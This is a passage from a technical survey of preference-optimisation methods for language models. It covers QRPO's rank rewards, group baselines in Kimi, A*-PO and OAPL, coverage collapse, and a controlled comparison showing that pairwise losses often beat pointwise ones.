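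The coding test used LeetCode problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Llama first had supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, then wrote 20 programs per problem, which served as both training and reference responses. The results are average shares of tests passed on new problems:

| Method | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 18.8% |
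| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

Matrenok and colleagues argue that QRPO wins because DPO and SimPO reduce the pass rate to a preference. REBEL's result doesn't fit this explanation well, because REBEL trains on the exact difference in pass rates and still scored 4 points below DPO. QRPO's lead over DPO is also uncertain. On the validation problems DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%, and each half of the test data contains only about 110 problems. The published error margins, 1.4 points for DPO and 1.0 for QRPO, reflect repeated sampling from one trained model and don't include variation between training runs.

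The best chat results also give little evidence about whether knowing the constant helps, because they came from low values of β, between 0.0003 and 0.003. At β = 0.0003 the constant is 0.998, so subtracting 1 instead would have barely changed the targets. The log-probability of a median response would have to fall by about 1,660 nats to reach its target, which is impossible in a usable model. All four of the best QRPO chat models came from less than halfway through training.

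Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that with such a low β, training mostly lowers the probability of responses and relies on generalisation to move that probability somewhere better, with no control over where it goes. They saw rapid improvement followed by sharp decline. When a model has to keep many different skills, they advise against such settings and recommend a higher β with several rounds of training.

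### How many reference responses are enough

A rank estimated from n reference responses has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). With ten samples, this is about 0.16 for a median response, or 1.6 nats after dividing by β = 0.1, compared with 37 nats in the example with raw rewards.

The researchers varied n, the number of reference responses, for Llama on Magpie-Air. With off-policy responses, written by the starting model, results improved steadily as n grew. With the dataset's offline responses, written by a stronger model, one to three reference responses gave nearly the best result. The stronger model's responses score higher than almost everything the starting model writes, so a few samples are enough to place them near the top. The starting model's own responses lie in the middle of the range, where a rank estimated from a small sample can easily be wrong.

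β affects the choice between the two kinds of data. At β = 0.1, off-policy data overtook offline data with relatively few reference responses, and the lead remained as n increased. At β = 0.003, the offline data gave the best results of all, and off-policy training needed many reference responses to come close.

For the main comparison, QRPO used 20 reference responses per prompt on LeetCode, three on UltraFeedback and one on Magpie-Air. With one reference response, the rank is either 0 or 1, so QRPO trained on Magpie-Air with binary labels for whether a response did at least as well as that single sample. These labels are crude but correct on average, since a response of true rank 0.8 gets a 1 80% of the time, and the errors can average out over many prompts. Still, the Magpie-Air results can't show the benefit of a detailed reward.

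### What ranking gives up

Ranks discard the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose the reference model's answers to one prompt all score between 0.80 and 0.81, while its answers to another range from 0 to 1. The best answers to the two prompts have the same target, and so do the median answers, although the choice between answers hardly matters on the first prompt. If the differences on that prompt are only noise in the reward model, QRPO trains on the noise as strongly as on the larger differences in the second.

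The optimal model for ranks therefore differs from the optimal model for raw rewards. Sometimes this is an advantage. With normally distributed rewards and β equal to a tenth of their standard deviation, the optimal model for raw rewards would score 10 standard deviations above the reference model on average, far outside any reward model's training data. With ranks and β = 0.1, the average gain is about 1.5 standard deviations.

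For tasks where even ranks are the wrong shape, Matrenok and colleagues suggest applying an increasing function f to them. The constant is still one number for all prompts:

V = β · log ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt

For example, f can turn the ranks back into normally distributed rewards, for which Z = exp(1/(2β²)). But this gives every prompt the same spread, so it doesn't recover the original differences. It also needs an adjustment for finite samples, because a response that beats every reference response has a rank of 1, which this f would turn into an infinite reward.

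Binary rewards cause more serious trouble because they produce ties. If 40% of the reference model's responses are good, every good response has a rank of 1 and every bad one a rank of 0.6. With β = 0.1 and the usual constant of 0.770, every good response should become 10 times as likely, which would give the good responses an impossible total probability of 4. If every response to a prompt is good, they all tie at rank 1 and get a positive target, which is the same problem the classifiers in the previous section had.

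Failures can tie too. If all 20 programs for a hard problem fail every test, each has a rank of 1. At β = 0.01, the setting of the best LeetCode run, the loss then trains the model to make each program 100 times as likely.

When a reward has fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues propose computing Z for each prompt from how often each value occurs among the reference responses. This corrects the total probability, but the constant again varies between prompts and must be estimated. Ranks are also a poor reward here. If only 1% of solutions to a problem are correct, a wrong solution has a rank of 0.99, so at β = 0.1 the best model raises the share of correct solutions only to 1.1%. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, it would raise the share to 99.6%. Matrenok and colleagues have not tested the binary version, and they leave its noise as an open question.

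Ranks also become less informative once the trained model has clearly overtaken the reference model, because nearly everything it writes ranks at the top. The proposed remedy is to train in rounds and replace the reference model after each. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds at one β produce the same model as a single round at β/N, but their proof keeps the reward fixed, while ranks change with the reference model. If the ranks are recomputed, each round at β = 0.1 can make a top response 10 times as likely, so two rounds can make it 100 times as likely. A single round at β = 0.05 would make it only 20 times as likely. Developers who recompute the ranks should therefore expect the model to change much faster than it would with a fixed reward.

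### Use in Apertus

QRPO was later used at large scale to train Apertus, a family of open multilingual models from the Swiss AI Initiative, which also funded the QRPO research. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the page for the 70-billion-parameter model, lists QRPO as the alignment step after supervised fine-tuning, so the method evidently runs at that size. It is harder to tell how much QRPO contributed, because the benchmark tables in *Apertus* (2025) compare the finished models with other developers' models, which differ in many other ways.

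The next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), went back to pairs. A judge model scored single responses, and the developers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt for DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model trained first on a fixed dataset and then on fresh responses, while the 8-billion-parameter model used only fresh ones. Alignment raised the average on the developers' own benchmark suite from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. These figures compare DPO only with the model before alignment, so they don't show whether QRPO would have done better or worse with the same scores.

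## Estimating the constant from several responses to the same prompt

QRPO makes the prompt constant known by changing the reward. When a program or a reward model can score fresh responses, a developer can instead keep the raw reward and estimate V(x) from a group of responses to the same prompt. Training then minimises

[β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x,y) − V̂(x))]²

where V̂(x) is the estimate. This is DRO's squared error with a short calculation in place of the learned value function. Some methods keep the starting model as the reference throughout. Others use a recent copy of the trained model, freeze it for a round of training, and then replace it with a newer copy.

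### The mean and the log-mean-exp

Papers usually call V̂ the baseline and r − V̂ the advantage. For a group of n responses from the reference model, the two usual baselines are

group mean: V̂ = (r₁ + … + r_n)/n

log-mean-exp: V̂ = β · log[(exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_n/β))/n]

The log-mean-exp is the definition of V(x) applied to a sample. The mean is simpler, but it approximates V(x) only when β is large compared with the differences in reward.

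Suppose the reference model writes four solutions to a maths problem and one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Baseline | V̂ | Target score, correct | Target score, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, any β | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Log-mean-exp, β = 0.5 | 0.477 | +0.523 | −0.477 |
| Log-mean-exp, β = 0.1 | 0.861 | +0.139 | −0.861 |

With the log-mean-exp at β = 0.5, the correct solution should become 2.84 times as likely and each wrong one 0.39 times as likely. These factors average 1 over the group, as they should. Using the mean instead gives factors of 4.48 and 0.61, which average 1.58. At β = 0.1, the factors from the mean average 452. If the reference model solves the problem a quarter of the time, no model can meet the targets set by the mean, and training ends in a compromise between them.

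As β goes to infinity, the log-mean-exp approaches the mean, 0.25. As β goes to zero, it approaches the highest reward in the group, 1. The correct solution's target score then shrinks towards zero, but the factor applied to its probability approaches 4, which is the maximum because it would raise a probability of 0.25 to 1. If all the responses earn the same reward, both baselines equal that reward and every target is zero, so a problem that the model always solves or never solves calls for no change to the model.

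### Kimi's objective

The best-known use of this loss is in the Kimi models. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes training that runs in rounds, like REBEL's.

At the start of each round, the current model becomes the reference and generates several solutions to each problem. A checker or reward model labels each solution 1 or 0, and the model trains on the squared loss. The team also resets the optimiser every round, because a new reference model changes the optimisation problem.

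The Kimi team derived the log-mean-exp baseline but found that the mean works well in practice. They justify the mean by noting that it agrees with β · log Z when β is very large, but this gives little support for using it when β is small, because the two are then far apart. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Kimi K2* (2025) also uses the mean.

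The team left out a value network, which rates partial solutions, because it would mark down a mistaken step even if the model later corrected it. They wanted the model to learn this kind of trial and error, so they rewarded only the final answer.

The group has a second use in controlling length. Each solution gets a number

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

where the shortest and longest solutions are those in its group. A correct solution receives λ as extra reward, and a wrong one receives λ only if it is negative. The shortest correct solution can therefore gain 0.5, while a long wrong one loses up to 0.5, before the team applies a weight to the whole term. Early tests suggested that this slows learning at first, so they add it only after a period of ordinary training.

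### Weighted likelihood with a penalty

Expanding the square shows how the loss relates to more familiar methods. Write A for the advantage r − V̂ and ℓ for the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref). Then

(β·ℓ − A)² = A² − 2β · [A·ℓ − (β/2)·ℓ²]

The term A² doesn't depend on the trained model, and ℓ differs from log π_θ only by the fixed number log π_ref. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising

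A · log π_θ(y|x) − (β/2) · [log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²

The left-hand term is supervised fine-tuning with each response weighted by its advantage, so responses below the baseline become less likely. The right-hand term is the same penalty as in DRO's gradient. In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) use this identity to study what such losses actually optimize.

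As in DRO, one step of training moves the parameters in the direction

(A − β·ℓ) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

If the reference is a fresh copy of the trained model, ℓ is zero at the start of the round, so the first step is A · ∇ log π_θ, the classic policy gradient with V̂ as its baseline. Later steps differ because the responses come from an older version of the model and the penalty is on the squared log-ratio.

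The loss also has no importance weights, the probability ratios that PPO and GRPO use to correct for older data. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and multiplies the result by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It clips that ratio to a narrow range so that a few tokens can't dominate the update.

### Why a wrong baseline matters more with old responses

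As the section on DRO explained, an error in V̂ has no average effect when the model trains on its own current responses. This changes when the responses are old. For example, suppose the model solved a problem 25% of the time when it wrote the group, and now solves it 60% of the time. Suppose also that its only parameter is the log-odds of a correct answer. Raising that parameter increases the log-probability of a correct answer at a rate of 0.4 and lowers that of a wrong answer at a rate of 0.6.

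If V̂ is too high by e, every response adds −e times its rate to the step. The average rates are

fresh responses: 0.60 · 0.4 − 0.40 · 0.6 = 0

old responses: 0.25 · 0.4 − 0.75 · 0.6 = −0.35

An error in the baseline cancels when the responses are sampled from the current model. When they come from an earlier version, a baseline that is too high by e adds 0.35e to each step, which pushes the model further from that version. A baseline that is too low pulls the model back towards it.

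Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), from Tang and colleagues, updates the baseline during training instead of using a fixed estimate. The baseline for each response is the average of reward minus current score over the other responses in the group. For the group above with β = 0.5, the baseline starts near the average reward and settles at 0.477, much as DRO's learned V does, so old responses don't bias the result. With two responses per prompt, the update depends only on the difference between their rewards and the difference between their scores, as in REBEL.

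AGRO also has a version for responses sampled from the model as it trains. Changing the model then changes which responses appear in the data, so the gradient of the loss has an extra term. Tang and colleagues prove that training with or without this term has the same optimum, although the model's updates differ during training.

### A*-PO: estimating the constant before training

If the reference model never changes, neither does V(x), so one estimate per prompt is enough. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples from the reference model once before training and then learns from responses from any source. On competitive programming, the method solved more problems than PPO when given ten attempts at each. It also ran about 85% faster, partly because it less often had to copy new weights to the machines that generate responses.

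Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use the same idea in A*-PO. The starting model writes eight solutions to every problem, and their log-mean-exp gives V̂. During training, the current model writes only one solution per problem, and the squared loss compares it with the stored V̂. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the MATH dataset:

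| | Training time | Peak memory | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 62.8% |
| PPO | 20.5 hours | 93% | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 hours | 78% | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.7 hours | 99% | 74.6% |
| A*-PO | 11.0 hours | 77% | 76.2% |

The time for A*-PO includes generating the solutions before training. Its lead in accuracy is small, at 1.6 points or eight problems, and it had no such lead with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. GRPO also computed its mean and standard deviation from only two solutions per problem, which is very few. The saving in time is more convincing. In a test with much longer solutions, A*-PO took 49 hours, against 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, with about the same average accuracy for all three. PPO was better at solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, at 55.0% against 50.8% for A*-PO.

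Eight solutions per problem seem to be enough, since accuracy rose as the number grew from one and levelled off at about eight. A*-PO trains on fresh responses, so a better V̂ should not change the average direction of its steps. The improvement probably came from less noise in those steps. Skipping problems where none of the eight solutions was correct cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy.

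Such small samples would be useless for the normally distributed rewards in the section on QRPO. Rewards of 1 and 0 are easier, because Z then depends only on how often the reference model succeeds. Brantley and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed depends on the lowest success rate among the prompts, even when β is tiny. Eight samples can still be too few for a hard problem. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, all eight solutions are wrong in 66% of cases, and V̂ is then zero. The true V is 0.14 at β = 0.5 and 0.70 at β = 0.1, so the error is smaller with a larger β.

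Brantley and colleagues use β = 0.5 to compute V̂ but β = 0.001 in the loss, to let the model move further from the reference model. The derivation requires the two values to be equal. With β = 0.001, the target of +0.523 in the group with one correct solution corresponds to a rise of 523 nats in log-probability, but correct solutions as a whole can gain at most log 4, or 1.4 nats. The penalty is also weak, since a change of 10 nats reduces the advantage by only 0.01. With these settings, A*-PO is close to an ordinary policy gradient with a precomputed baseline.

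### OAPL: probabilities from the system that wrote the responses

Large training runs use separate programs to generate responses and to update the model. The generating program, called the inference engine, is built for speed and computes slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Its weights may also be several updates old. If the two programs' log probabilities differ by 0.001 nats per token, always in the same direction, they differ by 10 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens, which is a probability ratio of about 22,000.

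GRPO needs importance weights to correct for this. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the inference engine as the reference model. Its method, OAPL, divides by the probabilities that the engine computed when it generated each response. The same engine also generated the group of responses that gives V̂, so the samples come from exactly the reference model's distribution, as the formula for V(x) requires. Any difference between the trainer's probabilities and the engine's becomes part of the score.

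The engine keeps its weights for a fixed number of updates and then receives the latest ones. At that point OAPL also deletes all earlier responses, so no group mixes responses from two versions of the model. The estimate V̂ is again the log-mean-exp over eight responses.

Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, copying the trained weights to the model that generated responses once every 50 updates. Their GRPO baseline used responses at most one update old, but OAPL scored higher on all three sets of competition problems. OAPL also remained stable when the interval was 100 updates. Responses became much less varied during training with GRPO but not with OAPL. However, the accuracy comparison uses each run's best result on the test problems, which favours a method whose results fluctuate.

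In the coding experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight programs for each problem, trained on them for about 400 updates, then wrote a new set for 4,000 of the problems and trained on that. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other developers had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 programs, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower score they measured themselves. They also used the test problems to choose the best of four OAPL checkpoints.

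Like A*-PO, OAPL uses one value of β for V̂ and another in the loss. Ritter and colleagues chose 1 for V̂ and 0.001 for the loss by trying four combinations on the mathematics task.

### Deliberately cautious baselines

Sakhi and colleagues offer an explanation for why two values of β work better than one. With old responses, V̂ helps to determine which model training ends at. Suppose the old model solves a problem 25% of the time and the data contain its responses in the right proportions. Solving for the optimum of the squared loss gives these success rates:

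| Baseline | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact V | 71% | 99.99% |
| Mean reward | 60% | 94.5% |
| Mean reward − β | 44% | 88% |

A lower baseline leaves the model closer to the old one, for the reason given earlier. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism, and they see it as useful protection when a few lucky samples could otherwise dominate the update. Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the mean by another route. They show that the loss with a mean baseline equals

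(error in the differences between scores) + β² · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)²

so it contains a hidden penalty for leaving the reference model. This is the implicit regularisation in the title of *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*.

The log-mean-exp has the opposite problem in small groups. At β = 0.1, its targets add up to a total probability of only 0.63 when averaged over all the groups of four responses that the old model might write. Training gives nearly all of the missing probability to the correct responses, which become four times as likely, although their average target was a factor of 2.5. Sakhi and colleagues prove that the total is always below 1 when rewards vary, and that the optimum then becomes very sensitive to small errors in the advantage.

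In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, using β = 0.001 everywhere gives a V̂ of 0.9986. The correct solution then has an advantage of 0.0014 and each wrong one has −0.9986, so training consists almost entirely of making wrong solutions less likely. With OAPL's β of 1 for V̂, the advantages are +0.64 and −0.36, which are much closer to those obtained by using the mean reward as V̂.

Sakhi and colleagues propose the mean minus β as a baseline, which needs only one value of β. They compared it with the log-mean-exp on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using groups of four responses. With responses up to 32 updates old, training with the log-mean-exp became unstable at small β and the model's responses lost their variety, while the new baseline worked with β at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The new baseline also gave higher rewards when the responses were up to 128 or 256 updates old.

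This is weaker evidence against OAPL than it appears, because the test used the same β for V̂ and the loss, which Ritter and colleagues had avoided. It also doesn't show that subtracting β is necessary. At β = 0.001 the new baseline is almost identical to the plain mean, so the result mainly supports the Kimi team's earlier choice of the plain mean.

### Coverage collapse and resetting the reference

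Huang and colleagues ask how a training method should treat the good answers a model can already produce. They measure coverage by the average number of samples the model needs to produce one of the best possible responses. A model that gives such a response 17% of the time needs about six samples.

They prove that a plain policy gradient can ruin good coverage even as the average reward rises at every step. One way this can happen is that common answers learn faster. Suppose a model has one free parameter per answer. It gives the best answer, worth 1, a probability of 17% and a decent answer, worth 0.9, a probability of 50%. The rest of the probability covers a great many worthless answers. The average reward is 0.62, and a policy gradient step changes each parameter by the answer's probability times its lead over that average:

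best answer: 0.17 · (1 − 0.62) = 0.065

decent answer: 0.50 · (0.9 − 0.62) = 0.14

The decent answer gains so much more that the best one becomes slightly less likely after rescaling. In the construction Huang and colleagues use for their proof, the best answer eventually becomes so rare that training stalls. Training then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε to get within ε of the highest reward, although the starting model would have found the best answer in about six attempts.

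A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this. β has to be very small for the model to get close to the highest reward, and a penalty that weak starts to pull the model back only after coverage has collapsed.

Their remedy is to use a large β and replace the reference with the current model after every round. Each round then allows only a small, safe improvement, but the improvements add up. If every round reaches its exact optimum, t rounds at β amount to one round at β/t, as in the section on QRPO. The model is then proportional to

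π_start(y|x) · exp(t · r(x,y)/β)

and its average reward is within β · log(C)/t of the maximum, where C is the starting model's coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, the gap is below 0.1 after 18 rounds. The best answers also never become rarer than they were at the start. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for rounds that end close enough to their optimum. In that case, on most prompts, the model still gives the best answers at least half as often as the starting model did.

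Kimi's method resets its reference this way, and so does OAPL when it updates the inference engine. A*-PO and Soft Policy Optimization keep the starting model as their reference. Brantley and colleagues prove that A*-PO reaches a nearly optimal model efficiently, which seems to contradict the theory of coverage collapse. But their result for ordinary gradient descent assumes that the model's responses stay varied enough for it to keep learning in every direction, and a model whose coverage has collapsed nearly violates that assumption.

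In the theoretical analysis, the mean baseline needs a larger β to control its bias, and therefore more steps, but one extra response is enough to estimate it. The log-mean-exp baseline allows a smaller β but needs groups whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε. According to the upper bounds, halving the remaining gap in reward takes about 11 times as many steps and samples with the mean, and 8 times as many steps and 16 times as many samples with the log-mean-exp.

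These guarantees cover only models that learn linear weights on fixed features, with rewards that are linear in the same features. They also treat a response as a single choice, not as a sequence of tokens. For practical training, Huang and colleagues suggest taking more than the usual one to four steps per round, and tuning β together with the number of steps and the batch size.

### What a log of user feedback lacks

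Like NCA, these methods can't learn from a log with one response per prompt. The mean and the log-mean-exp of a single reward both equal that reward, so the response's target score is zero whatever the user clicked. AGRO's baseline is undefined, because it averages over the other responses and there are none.

A*-PO trains on one response per prompt, but it first needs eight scored responses from the reference model. As with QRPO, a developer would have to train a reward model on the log to score them, and the reward model's mistakes would affect both the reward and the baseline.

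OAPL also requires the reference probabilities to come from the system that wrote the responses, and click logs rarely include them. A developer who still has that system's weights can recompute them approximately. Without the weights, the developer has to use another model as the reference, and a group of logged responses no longer gives an estimate of the right constant, however large the group is.

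## Pointwise against pairwise losses: the controlled evidence

A developer who can score several responses per prompt can use the scores in a pointwise loss or turn them into pairs for DPO. The Apertus developers went back to DPO. Earlier comparisons don't settle which choice is better, because KTO, BCO, NCA and QRPO each did well against DPO mainly in tests by their own creators, and those tests used different data, models and settings. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared four pairwise and four pointwise losses on the same data and tuned each one separately.

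### Eight losses under one protocol

To make each chat model, the researchers fine-tuned a base model on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, then trained it on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback with one of eight losses. In the table, ℓ is the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref), a is the average log-probability per token, and o is ORPO's log-odds. The subscripts w and l mark the preferred and the rejected response.

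| Loss | Type | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | −log σ(β(ℓ_w − ℓ_l)) |
| IPO | pairwise | (ℓ_w − ℓ_l − 1/(2β))² |
| SimPO | pairwise | −log σ(β(a_w − a_l) − γ) |
| ORPO | pairwise | −log σ(β(o_w − o_l)) |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | −σ(βℓ_w) + σ(βℓ_l) |
| NCA | pointwise | −log σ(βℓ_w) − ½ log σ(−βℓ_w) − ½ log σ(−βℓ_l) |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | −log σ(ℓ_w − ℓ_l) + (ℓ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ℓ_l + 1/(2β))² |
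| ASFT | pointwise | −log σ(βo_w) − log σ(−βo_l) |

APO-Zero, a form of anchored preference optimisation, has the same loss as KTO with equal weights and a reference point of zero, apart from an additive constant. Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) combines a pairwise term with pointwise squared errors that give every preferred response a target score of +½ and every rejected one −½. DRO would set the same targets for rewards of 1 and 0 if V(x) were 0.5 on every prompt.

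ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) is a classifier's cross-entropy loss with the log-odds as the logit. It is an upper bound on ORPO's loss, just as ordinary cross-entropy is on DPO's. ORPO and ASFT use the same score and differ only in whether the loss is pairwise, so comparing them is an especially well-controlled test of that difference.

ORPO and ASFT originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, without a β. In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, separating the two stages raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. Adding and tuning β then helped both methods, but it helped ASFT more.

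For each loss, the researchers tried at least six values of β, usually with four learning rates. The tuning budget did not favour the pairwise losses, since on the 8-billion-parameter model they tried three learning rates for DPO and IPO and only one for SimPO. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

### Results on summaries, chat and maths

On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did about equally well with nearly every loss. GPT-4o preferred its summaries to the dataset's own between 90.2% and 92.6% of the time, and APO-Zero had the highest figure. Only ASFT fell behind, at 87.2%. The chat results were less even:

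| | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 6.6 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
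| ASFT | 10.6 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks, and the same split appeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table shows each loss at its best settings, so a lucky run could inflate a score. However, the split at 8 billion parameters remains when each loss's three best AlpacaEval results are averaged, with averages of 25.7 to 27.1 for the pairwise losses and 20.3 to 22.8 for the pointwise ones.

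Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the split by calculating how often a random division of the eight losses into two groups of four would produce a gap this large. There are 70 such divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The results reached that minimum on all four chat measures for the 8-billion-parameter model and on two for the 3-billion-parameter model, Arena-Hard and the AlpacaEval win rate without length control. It would therefore be too strong to say that the smaller model shows no difference. The test treats each loss as one observation and doesn't account for variation between training runs.

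Longer answers may explain part of the gap. Controlling for length cut the pairwise losses' lead on AlpacaEval from 1.5 points to 0.5 at 3 billion parameters, and from 7.4 points to a still large 5.1 at 8 billion.

For maths, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and tested them on six benchmarks that a program can mark, without relying on a judge's preferences. They also tried two further kinds of score, each in a pairwise and a pointwise loss. One comes from AlphaPO, a variant of SimPO that transforms the length-normalised probability using an extra parameter. The other is −β·π_ref/π_θ, which f-DPO's method gives for the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

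| Average accuracy | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO | 28.9–30.2% | 31.5–32.8% |
| APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT | 28.4–29.4% | 30.8–31.0% |
| AlphaPO score, pairwise | 29.5% | 31.6% |
| AlphaPO score, pointwise | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Opposite-KL score, pairwise | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Opposite-KL score, pointwise | 26.4% | 27.5% |

The two groups' scores overlap at 7 billion parameters but not at 14 billion, where the average gap is 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues had found that NCA scored 10 points higher than DPO after training a Mistral model on data from the same source. But with both losses tuned, DPO scored higher than NCA by 1.6 points on the smaller Qwen model and 2.0 points on the larger.

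Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the type of loss matters more than the type of score. This holds between the reference-relative score and the log-odds, since DPO and ORPO both reached 32.8% on the larger Qwen model. It doesn't hold for scores in general, because replacing DPO's score with the opposite-KL score lowered the result by 4.4 points, about three times the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses.

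### Why pointwise losses might do worse

Their explanation has four premises:

1. Scores can shift together for all the responses to one prompt, by an amount that differs between prompts.
2. A pairwise loss ignores such shifts, while a pointwise loss pushes the model to change them.
3. A model has limited capacity, so learning to correct the shifts leaves less for ranking responses.
4. The cost shows up at intermediate difficulty. On an easy task the model has capacity for both jobs, and on a very hard one it does neither well.

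The claim about the losses is a matter of algebra. Adding a small amount to both scores in a pair leaves any pairwise loss unchanged. Cross-entropy changes at the rate

σ(score(y_w)) + σ(score(y_l)) − 1

which is zero only when the two scores are equal and opposite. At scores of −2 and −3 the rate is −0.83. Training pushes the preferred score up with a weight of 0.88 and the rejected one down with a weight of only 0.05, so the net push on their common level is upwards.

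At the settings that worked best, though, this push was probably weak. NCA and Cal-DPO did best on the 8-billion-parameter chat model with β = 0.0003, where a log-ratio of 100 nats gives a score of only 0.03. If both responses have fallen by 100 nats, NCA pushes the preferred response up with a weight of 0.261 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.246. The part that moves both together is only 6% as large as either push, compared with about 12% for Cal-DPO. At this β, Cal-DPO's target for the preferred response is a gain of 1,667 nats, which is more than any ordinary response can gain.

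These settings suggest another possible cause. DPO did best with β = 0.003. At that value, its weight on a pair falls from 0.50 to 0.35 as the gap grows from 0 to 200 nats. NCA's weights hardly change over that range, so it keeps giving almost the same weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The pairwise losses may have gained from reducing the weight on those pairs, not from ignoring the level.

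A toy problem tests the role of capacity. Each of 2,000 prompts is a number x between 0 and 1. Each prompt has two responses, also numbers, and the higher one nearly always wins. In the biased version, both responses gain 0.9 when x is below 0.5. A small network takes the prompt and one response and outputs a score. The number of units in its hidden layer, from 1 to 8, stands for the model's capacity.

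Without the bias, all the losses ranked the responses equally well. With the bias, the results depended on the number of hidden units in the network. There was no clear difference with one unit, the pairwise losses ranked the responses better with three, and all the losses did about equally well with more than four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the difference between prompts from the scores, as the explanation predicts.

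The toy problem shows that the mechanism can work, but its design almost guarantees the result. The network receives each response's quality as an input, so it can rank two responses without using the prompt. To remove the bias, it must also learn a step at x = 0.5. In a language model, the two tasks may not compete so directly. The reference-relative score also starts at zero for every response, so any shift between prompts has to arise during training. Log-odds, by contrast, start at different levels on different prompts, and ASFT, the only pointwise loss that uses them, did worst in the 8-billion-parameter chat tests.

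On real data, the share of score variation that lay between prompts was higher after pairwise training than after pointwise training for the 8-billion-parameter chat model, which fits the explanation. The results were mixed on the two 3-billion-parameter tasks. These measurements show only that pointwise losses reduce the shifts, not that the shifts make the model rank responses worse.

The premise about difficulty is the hardest to test, because nobody measured the difficulty of each task in advance. The researchers match the summaries to the toy network with ample capacity, the small chat model to the network with one unit, and the larger chat model to the one with three. They infer each match from the result it is supposed to explain. The maths benchmarks offer some independent support. On the larger Qwen model, DPO and Cal-DPO scored 87.3% and 87.6% on GSM8K's school problems. On the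 harder MATH500, the four main pairwise losses scored 54.2–55.0% and the pointwise ones 50.3–51.2%. On the still harder AIME 2024, all eight losses scored between 1.6% and 2.5%. But differences between any two methods tend to shrink when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

### Every label came from a comparison

In this study, the labels for the pointwise losses came from pairs, not from judgements of single responses. Each pair supplied one "good" and one "bad" response, so every prompt had an approval rate of exactly 50%. The pointwise losses therefore had to fit a level that the data gave no information about.

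The study also leaves out the methods that do most to correct the level. None of the eight losses learns a value for each prompt as DRO does, uses ranks as QRPO does, or even adjusts a shared threshold as BCO does. Giving each prompt its own constant would directly test whether pointwise losses are less accurate because they have to correct for shifts between prompts. If that is the reason, the gap between pointwise and pairwise losses should close.

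The results indicate that, for static sets of comparisons and models of about 7 billion parameters or more, splitting each pair into two single labels usually reduces performance somewhat. It never brought a clear gain in these tests.

### When probability moves to the wrong responses

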